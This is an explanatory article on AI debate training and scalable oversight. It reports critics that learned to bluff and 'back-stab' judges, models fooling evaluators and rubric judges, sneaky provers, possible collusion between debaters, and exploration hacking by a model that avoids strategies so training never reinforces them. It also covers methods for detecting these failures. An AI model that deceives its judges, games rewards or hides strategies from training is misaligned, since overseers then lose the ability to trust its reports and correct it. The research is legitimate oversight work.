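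The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. Other teams that trained critics in 2026 ran into the same problem.

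Even with the limits, the critic was far from honest. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps when it could find them. Otherwise it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles won it a few votes but seldom a majority. In one debate, the proposer had correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in the proposer's handling of a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

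Critics behaved this way whichever instructions they were trained with, because they all earned their reward by getting solutions rejected. One version of the instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Another asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution.

This troubles the researchers less than one might expect, because after training they would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. A lying critic does no harm as long as the proposer learns to give good answers. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They admit, though, that the critic's bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws fell short of this ideal and looked like judge hacking. The critic also has a built-in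 advantage, because it can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible objection.

The word limit is the least satisfying part of the result. A hundred words were enough to explain why a value of E was impossible, but may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long piece of work. OpenAI's human debaters had similar trouble explaining a change of meaning in 250 characters. If the critic has to leave out a valid objection for lack of space, the judge may reward the mistake the critic was meant to expose. Kenton and colleagues hope that a stronger judge or better rules would allow longer critiques, but they haven't yet shown this.

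### Would it work outside mathematics?

Competition problems have a single right answer, and the judge in this experiment could already solve about two thirds of them. The researchers care most about what they call fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research or writing code that is easy to maintain. On these, a judge has no definite answer to check an argument against, and it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. One way to test this would be to train small models with a weak judge and use a much stronger judge, which takes no part in training, in place of known answers.

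Mathematics may have made the judge's job harder in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. When the critic found a real mistake, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was wrong, which could mean solving the whole problem. In the debates Irving and colleagues had in mind, one false step was enough to decide the outcome. Because the judge ruled only on final answers, the experiment measured whether the proposer's answers improved, not whether its reasoning did.

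The judge and the players were also closely related models with similar training. A person supervising a far more capable AI may have quite different blind spots from such a judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that AI companies will probably use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make their set-up fairly realistic. People would then write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers.

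The most important assumption is that both players try to win. If a proposer and a critic were already working towards some other goal, the critic could let a bad solution pass, and the judge would see a debate with no reported flaws. In this experiment, a critic that did so would have lost exactly as much reward as the proposer gained, so training should discourage such collusion in a model that doesn't yet practise it. The researchers start with models that they believe are not misaligned enough to collude, and expect the competition to keep them that way. If a model might already be misaligned, they recommend training it with debate before using live debates to look for bad behaviour.

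## What happens when the critic learns to fool the judge?

A proposer can always try to win a debate by giving the right answer, but a critic facing a right answer has no honest way to win. Under the usual rules, the critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the answer, so it can either concede and get nothing or make up an objection. The critics that researchers trained in 2026 learned to make up objections. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does and whether the critic needs training at all.

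### Why the critic has more reason to bluff

The critic's incentive to bluff grows as the proposer improves. Suppose that 70% of the proposer's solutions are correct. A critic that objects only to the wrong ones, and always convinces the judge, wins 30% of its debates. If it also bluffs by objecting to the correct ones, and one bluff in five works, it wins another 14%. Once 95% of the solutions are correct, the critic wins only 5% of its debates with honest objections and 19% by bluffing, so almost four fifths of its reward comes from bluffing.

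The order of the speeches also favours the critic, which reads the finished solution before choosing an attack. In many versions of debate, the critic speaks last as well, and a false claim is safest in that final speech because the proposer never gets to answer it.

### The critic that agreed first and attacked last

In July 2026, a small research team published an experiment in which a critic learned to use both advantages. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, to play proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model was also the judge.

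The team tried two kinds of debate. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer against the judge without a critic and another on the known answers.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the known answers. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

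In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, however, the share of right verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by insisting that the solution was not a complete proof. In the four-turn debates, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared the solution incorrect in its final turn. The weak judge seemed unable to resist this strategy, which the team called "back-stab".

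### How a proposer can learn from a judge that keeps rejecting it

It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge was rejecting so much correct work. The explanation is probably in how the training algorithm uses rewards. The team ran eight debates on each problem and compared each proposer's reward r with the average of the eight:

advantage = r − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8.

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A correct solution therefore only has to win its debates more often than a wrong one does, even if it loses most of them.

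Suppose that four of the eight solutions are correct, and that the judge simply accepts or rejects each one. These numbers are invented:

| | Early in training | After the critic learns to bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Average extra reward for being correct | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Chance that all eight get the same verdict | 2% | 33% |

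When all eight solutions get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. In the second column this happens a third of the time, nearly always because the judge rejected all eight. Learning is slower and noisier, but it still goes in the right direction.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than the critic's behaviour. They come from a single random seed. The team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic, and did not test how much a truth-seeking note in the debaters' instructions contributed. The experiment also had no run with an untrained critic, so it can't show whether training the critic helped.

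The debaters could also write at most 768 tokens at a time. Kenton and colleagues argue that the model had nearly mastered MATH before training began, and that this limit artificially weakened it. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions within the limit. The critic's bluffing depends less on these details, since it appeared with both judges and in Google DeepMind's much larger experiment.

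### Does the critic need to learn at all?

If training makes critics dishonest, one option is not to train them. Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, tested this in 2026 by applying best-of-N to both players. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In debates with a rebuttal, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique, bringing the total to about 52,500 model calls and about $500 per question.

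The judge, usually the open model Qwen3.6-35B, had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. Its score J(a, c) for solution a and critique c was the probability it gave to "yes". With perfect optimisation on both sides, the procedure would select the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)].

The researchers could vary the two sides separately. To model an unoptimised critic, they averaged J over the critiques of a solution. To model an optimised one, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered J the most, as if the critic had picked the best of ten. They then selected the solution with the highest resulting score and checked it against the known answer.

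The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Without a critic, harder selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points, but on the programming problems it made the judge more confident and the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect and reduced judge hacking on the proofs.

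But optimising the critic added nothing measurable on any of the three tasks. Nor did it help measurably with other debaters and judges, or on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time. Selecting the strongest critiques from a small pool gives noisy results, though, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest benefit.

Optimising the critic seemed to help on five of the ten programming problems. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to the critic's ability to find a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. One of its published examples is less reassuring than it looks.

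The program has to calculate how many moves a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single sample. In one critique, the critic tried two arms of length 1, calculated that the right answer was 6, and found that the formula also gave 6. The judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. In a second critique, the critic tried the same input, calculated that the right answer was 4, and claimed that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

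Both calculations are wrong. The walker reaches the first tip in one move and returns to the centre in another. From there it has an even chance of stepping to the new tip or wasting two moves on the old one, so the remaining number of moves E satisfies

E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E),

which gives E = 3 and a total of 5. The formula does fail on this input, but neither critique showed that correctly. The second one won because its mistake happened to disagree with the formula. Selecting for the most damaging critique rewarded a confident miscalculation, and a similar one could have sunk a correct program.

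A follow-up by the researchers suggests what helped in the other cases. Extra critiques can help because averaging over many of them gives a steadier score, or because picking the harshest puts more pressure on the solution. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the harshest had very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programs and the puzzles, but on the formal proofs they made the judge more likely to accept a solution and the selected solutions less likely to be correct. On proofs, giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate. Elasky and colleagues, who also tested fixed models on programs and puzzles, found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. A last reply therefore doesn't reliably undo a critic's bluff, although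 it helped the weakened judge in Google DeepMind's training runs.

### Trained critics against fixed ones

In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than none, which suggests the opposite. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train too, but they publish no figures for these runs and do not describe the fixed critics in detail. The two experiments also differed in almost every way that could affect the result.

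| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Selecting among a fixed model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
| Proposer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no hidden reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with hidden reasoning |
| Judge | Usually Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight reasoned votes |
| Tasks | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs | Competition mathematics |
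| Critiques behind each score | Average over a pool of 50 | One |

The amount of optimisation is probably the most important difference. Best-of-20 can make an answer at most twenty times as common. If the model uses a trick in one answer out of 10,000, best-of-20 will select it at most 0.2% of the time, and a pool of 50 answers probably won't contain it. Reinforcement learning can multiply the trick's frequency repeatedly and spread it to other problems. A fixed critic that copes with an untrained proposer may therefore fail against a trained one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks, and that a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer starts to exploit the fixed one.

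The number of critiques per solution also matters. In Arcadia Alignment's test, even the "unoptimised" critic had 50 attempts at each solution, so one weak critique hardly affected the score. In DeepMind's main experiment, each solution received only one critique. A fixed critic might do much better in training if the reward were averaged over several of its critiques.

The two results also don't show much about the effect of the critic's instructions. Arcadia Alignment told its critic never to concede, so the fixed critic was already as one-sided as a trained one tends to become. The critic also had to write without reasoning privately first, and it often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. An untrained critic with time to think might have been stronger, and optimisation might then have added even less.

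An experiment that could settle the matter would use reinforcement learning throughout, with the same proposer, judge and problems, and compare five conditions:

- no critic
- a fixed critic that writes one critique per solution
- a fixed critic whose effect is averaged over, say, eight critiques
- a critic that trains first and is then frozen
- a critic that keeps training alongside the proposer

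Each condition would need to use several random seeds and run well past the point where the proposer without a critic starts to get worse. If accuracy eventually fell with both kinds of fixed critic but held with the one that keeps training, Kenton and colleagues would be right that the critic has to adapt. If averaging over a fixed critic's attempts were enough to hold accuracy steady, developers could avoid training a model to bluff. The frozen trained critic would show whether the critic's skill or its continued adaptation makes the difference.

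### Would penalties make the critic honest?

The July team suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. But the same judge who fell for the critique has to decide whether the proposer has shown this.

Suppose a critic gains 1 point when the judge accepts its objection and loses F points when the judge calls the objection baseless. If the judge accepts a bluff 20% of the time and calls it baseless 30% of the time, bluffing earns 0.2 − 0.3F points on average, so F has to exceed about 0.67 to deter it. Suppose also that the judge accepts a true but subtle objection only 30% of the time and mistakes it for a baseless one 50% of the time. Raising that objection earns 0.3 − 0.5F, which is negative once F exceeds 0.6. Any penalty large enough to stop the bluffs would also stop the critic from pointing out the subtle mistake. Penalties work only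 if the judge can tell bluffs from subtle true objections, and a judge who could do that would need less protection from bluffs.

Rewarding concessions has a different drawback. A critic could agree or disagree with a solution, as in the debates by Elasky and colleagues, and earn a reward whenever the verdict matched its position. That would give it an honest way to win when the solution is right. But suppose a solution is wrong and so persuasive that the judge would accept it 95% of the time without opposition, while the critic's best attack would get it rejected 60% of the time. The critic would earn more by agreeing, so it wouldn't point out the mistakes that the judge most needs help with.

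The critic would also risk something if it had to give a rival answer. A 2026 remake of the original image experiment tested this with a judge that saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. When the critic named its answer before the players revealed any squares, it often chose the proposer's answer, and then neither player had a reason to reveal anything useful. On handwritten digits, a judge that saw only the squares was right 58% of the time, compared with 92% when the critic attacked the proposer's answer without giving its own. Letting the critic name its answer at the end raised the judge's accuracy to 88%, which was still no better than when the critic gave no answer.

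### What competitive debating can and cannot teach

Human debaters have dealt with the last-mover advantage for decades. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former school debater, recommends two rules from American policy debate. Teams may introduce new arguments only in the long opening speeches, not in the shorter rebuttals. The speaking order also switches halfway through, so the side that proposes a change speaks first and last.

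The first rule would forbid the back-stab, since a critic that agreed in its opening speech couldn't claim a fatal flaw in its final one. It wouldn't stop a critic that bluffs from the start. It also relies on the judge to notice and ignore new arguments, which a weak judge may not do.

Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater, replied to the post with a similar rule, which requires every argument to appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. He also suggested having both sides speak at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its last speech to the proposer's. The July team had proposed this for the final statements. But both sides may still save their best attacks for the end, so Elasky would combine the two rules. Even with simultaneous speeches, the critic would have the advantage of having read the solution first.

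A more basic objection is that a complete opening case again restricts debate to arguments short enough to write out. Elasky and David Africa, another experienced debater, thought human debating is more useful for learning about failures than about remedies. Policy debaters read at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. These are human cases of judge hacking, and they occur even though people have been refining the rules of debating for a long time.

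### Training the judge as well

Developers could also train the judge, which stayed fixed in both training experiments. In the image experiment, a judge trained only on random squares was easy to exploit. As a lone player searched harder for misleading squares, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Adding an opponent kept accuracy roughly steady.

The researchers then trained the judge on the evidence that the players chose, and having an opponent no longer made the judge more accurate. On handwritten digits, a judge that could see the proposed answer was right 94.4% of the time without an opponent and between 93.3% and 94.1% in two-turn debates. In this simple setting, the opponent had mainly protected a judge that hadn't been trained on such evidence, and training the judge worked just as well.

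That remedy needs correct answers to train the judge on, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could train the judge on problems with known answers and hope that its scepticism carries over to others. They might have to repeat this often, because fine-tuned judges in a separate set of experiments struggled with answers from newer and stronger models. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than continually updating the source of reward, since the critic improves along with the proposer. In the July experiment, the Qwen judge deteriorated more slowly than the Llama one, which suggests that a more capable judge takes longer to fool.

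### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues consider a lying critic harmless as long as the proposer improves, since developers would discard the critic after training. The July experiment offers some support for this view, because the proposer improved even as the critic misled the judge more and more often.

The first problem with this view is that bluffs can replace real criticism. If the same stock accusation wins against both correct and incorrect solutions, the critic has little reason to look for actual mistakes. The proposer is then penalised regardless of the quality of its answer, which is close to training it against the judge alone. The proposer's accuracy can keep rising as long as the judge favours correct solutions without the critic's help, but the critic no longer guards against the judge's blind spots.

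The second problem is that a deployed model would keep what it learned as the critic, even if developers discarded the critic's speeches. In both training experiments, one model played both roles, so it spent about half its training learning to get solutions rejected, often by lying. In arguing for debate, Kenton and colleagues say they want to prevent reward hacking partly because they fear that a model rewarded for circumventing its users' intentions may come to act as though the ends justify the means. The same concern seems to apply to a critic rewarded for inventing quotations, and Africa warned that training models to be aggressive debaters could spread bad tendencies to the rest of their behaviour.

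Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The proposer in DeepMind's debates gave up its most blatant tricks even though the same model was bluffing as the critic, which suggests that a model can keep the two roles separate to some extent. But the researchers measured only mathematical accuracy and the judge's reliability, and left effects on deception and sycophancy for later work. Using a separate model as the critic would avoid most of the risk but take twice the memory. A fixed critic would avoid it too, so the dispute over whether fixed critics are good enough affects this risk as well as the cost of training.

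## How can this kind of failure be detected?

A developer who trains a model against a judge mainly sees the reward, which rises both when the answers improve and when the model learns to fool the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the right answers would show which is happening, but amplification and debate are meant for tasks where nobody has those answers. Every detection method therefore needs a substitute for the right answers, such as an easier task, an expert, a model trained to cheat or a better judge.

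### Rehearsing on problems with known answers

The most direct method is to run the whole training procedure on problems whose answers the developer knows, without using those answers in the reward. Kenton and colleagues did this with competition mathematics. A summary figure such as their Matthews correlation coefficient shows that a judge is getting worse, but not how, so the developer also has to track the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. A rise in wrong acceptances suggests that the proposer has found a trick, while a rise in wrong rejections suggests that the critic is misleading the judge. A developer who tracked only wrong acceptances would have missed most of the failure in the July 2026 experiment, where the critic talked the judge out of accepting correct solutions.

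It would be cheaper to measure the judge's errors before training and skip the rehearsal. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested how much such measurements reveal. They took 14 known kinds of worthless answer that fool some AI judges, measured how often each of seven judges accepted them, and then trained a small model against those judges. A judge's overall accuracy was a worse guide than a coin toss to which flaws the model would exploit. The best guide was what they call exposure, the number of times per training step that a flaw can be expected to earn a reward:

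exposure = answers per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. One flaw appears in 4% of them and the judge accepts it half the time, so its exposure is 5.1 accepted answers per step. Another appears in only 0.3% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 0.7. The model will probably exploit the common flaw first, although the judge is much more likely to accept the rare one when it appears. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

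These runs were somewhat artificial because Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce such answers, which it rarely did by itself (19 times in 174,760). All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. Exposure also failed to predict which flaws took over later in training. Above all, a developer can calculate exposure only for flaws that somebody has already thought of, and the tricks in debate training were unexpected.

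*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adds another reason to distrust accuracy measured beforehand. The experiment used monitors, detectors that penalise a model when they appear to catch it cheating. Artificial monitors that were wrong at random in 10% or 30% of cases worked at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors, unlike consistent ones, give a model nothing to exploit. A developer therefore has to test the judge under optimisation pressure, either by training against it or, with less compute but less thoroughly, by using best-of-N.

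### Letting experts score the result

Outside mathematics and programming, experts can take the place of an answer key. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses health advice as an example. A language model may know more about medicine than most people without reliably giving the best advice it could. People with no medical training try to get good advice from it using the oversight method being tested, and clinicians score the result. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must not contribute to the training at all, even by supplying data. Otherwise, the experiment would depend on help that won't be available once models surpass the experts.

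*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the idea into a research procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it works, and experts check it only after that. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and start again, looking for one that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt and know that they have.

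Their own trial gave participants multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long stories, with five minutes per story. Participants could question a chatbot freely.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

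Recchia and colleagues later questioned whether these gains reflected any real oversight, but the confidence figures matter more for detection. When the participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the story questions. Without an answer key, the participants could not have noticed that they were overconfident.

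The trial also left out much of the procedure. An answer key replaced the experts, and nobody trained the model. The participants saw the right answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was good enough. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person outperformed the model and so was not a weak overseer.

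Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who were not software experts guided a model as it wrote the requirements for a product. An expert who had taken no part in the writing then scored how well the document matched what the users wanted.

A sandwiching experiment can reveal judge hacking only if it uses the non-experts' verdicts as a reward, so that the model can learn which flawed answers they accept. Wen and colleagues' programming study came close to this. But sandwiching is impossible on tasks where the model already surpasses every expert.

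### Measuring whether lying pays

A judge's accuracy can be misleading even when the right answers are available. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge following OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate without checking any of the answers.

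They propose to measure how much better an agent does by telling the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice on the same question, once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for a false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent defended. The agent score difference is

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false).

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

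| Case | Judge's belief in a truthful agent | Judge's belief in a lying agent | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth has an advantage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| OpenTrust | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lying has an advantage | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.25 |

In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate gave true answers the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than the judge answering alone, apparently because conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues scored these results with a related measure instead of logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

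ASD suits this problem better than accuracy does, because training follows the difference in reward. But an average can hide the cases that an agent will learn to exploit. Suppose that on 95 questions out of 100 the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.9 and a liar with probability 0.3, and that on the other five it believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.95. The average ASD is 1.04, only slightly below the 1.10 it would be without those five questions, yet on those five the agent earns more by lying. Developers should therefore also count the questions with a negative ASD.

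This benchmark also relies on models that are told to argue for a false answer. These models haven't been trained against the judge, so a good score shows only that lying doesn't help models without that training.

### Training a model to cheat on purpose

Researchers can test how well a model could learn to fool an evaluator by training one to get wrong answers past it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier model to recognise correct solutions, then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then added the sneaky solutions to the next verifier's training data and repeated the cycle.

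To measure the verifiers' robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate cheating models against each one and counted the training steps until one succeeded. Attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers that had used a hundredth of the prover's computing power in their initial training. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a cheating model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If so, this could be a problem for debates in which the judge and debaters are closely related, but the researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

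They also gave human contractors 45 seconds to check each solution, and the contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky ones as the rounds went on. This suggests that mistakes chosen to fool a small model also fool people in a hurry, though the researchers describe this pilot study as potentially flawed.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with more control over the evaluator's weaknesses. The model played a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on the table it refers to. A fixed program did the guessing, and the true score was the number of good words it picked before it picked a bad one. Each overseer estimated that score with a known flaw. One ignored two of the four bad words, while another considered all four but underestimated how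 closely two of them matched the clue.

Each model was trained twice, once for the overseer's approval alone and once with an added incentive to do well with the flawed overseer and badly with a flawless one. The arrows in the table show the effect of that incentive.

| Overseer's flaw | Critic | True score | Accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores two bad words | No | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
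| Ignores two bad words | Yes | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Underrates two bad words | No | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Underrates two bad words | Yes | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

In the first row, the overseer's estimate of the score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell by more than a third. A critic solved most of the problem when the overseer had overlooked a word, because the critic could point to it. The critic helped less when the overseer still misjudged the word after seeing it.

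A commenter noted, however, that the most damaging objection a critic could make in this game was always the true one, so the critic had no way to bluff. The experiment therefore left out the failure that dominated the debate training of 2026. A better test would reward a critic for getting good answers rejected and measure how often it succeeds.

If a model trained to cheat fails to fool an overseer, that is weak evidence of safety. In the Codenames experiment, a simple search through candidate clues exploited the careless overseer more effectively than the trained model did, reducing the true score to 1.12, compared with 1.73 for the model. Both experiments also needed the right answers to reward cheating, so developers can run such tests only where they could have checked the answers anyway.

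### Does the critic know more than the judge?

For developers who want to use debate, Elasky and colleagues propose an audit that takes fewer resources. A critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. Developers can measure both before any training, using fixed models and problems with known answers.

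For the comparison, the judge first classifies answers as correct or wrong without hearing any arguments, and the critic classifies the same answers. Elasky and colleagues scored both with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375.

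To measure the judge's checking, researchers reviewed transcripts with a fixed list of questions, such as whether the judge had worked anything out for itself or only cited the speakers. The percentages below are for correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
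| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the bottom two pairings, debate produced no significant gain, and the critic classified answers no better than the judge did. A more obvious measure, whether a debater is better at checking answers than at producing them, would not have singled out these pairings, because every debater was better at checking. In the other three pairings, debate cut wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points without causing many more wrong rejections. The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt halved it for the larger Qwen pairing.

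The audit covered only five pairings, so its finding is a promising hypothesis. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough. The result also describes models before training. When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which is good only while the critic is trying to classify answers correctly. A critic trained to win may still classify answers correctly in private but stop reporting those classifications to the judge. A developer would need to repeat the audit throughout training and compare the critic's statements to the judge with its private classifications.

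### Stronger judges and closer reading

When there is no answer key, a developer can check for this failure with a better judge that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an answer mentions a certain risk. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met and had three stronger models grade the same answers on them. The share of these newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

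*Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 training steps and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as the warning sign. The size of the gap at any one time means little, since one judge may be more generous than the other, but a constant difference in generosity can't make the gap grow.

But the stronger judge can also be fooled, and then both scores rise together. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes models that trained against judges with private reasoning and learned to fool the held-out judge too, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. The rubric can also be at fault. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges assessing the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and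 less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, the two likelihoods converge. When they stop converging, training is probably no longer teaching the model anything useful. In all four main runs, the convergence stopped within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The method can't detect whether the rubric itself asks for the wrong things.

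Scores show that something has changed, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out what. This is how researchers discovered the proposer that wrote its own favourable verdicts and the critic that agreed at first and attacked only at the end. AI can do some of the reading. In *Checking the Checkers*, an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six training runs in which hacking had occurred. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to test such auditors by deliberately biasing the judge and checking whether the auditor notices the model exploiting the bias. In programming, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and that extra hidden tests added little.

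Ambiguous cases are harder to detect, and finding them through human spot checks takes a lot of reading. If 1% of the accepted answers contain a trick, a reviewer has to read about 300 of them for a 95% chance of encountering one. If the reviewer recognises the trick only half the time, they have to read about 600. Reading more doesn't help if the reviewer has the same blind spot as the judge, or if the flaw is one false step among thousands, which a random check is likely to miss. Spot checks are therefore most useful when the reviewer has something the judge lacked, such as more time, the original sources or the means to repeat an experiment.

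### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what all this evidence would have to support. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

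1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small after deployment, because debates and training continue.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

A model could undermine the first claim by exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a critic might never try a good objection that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed check is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the proposer had already found a strong strategy. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone yet knows how to establish this reliably.

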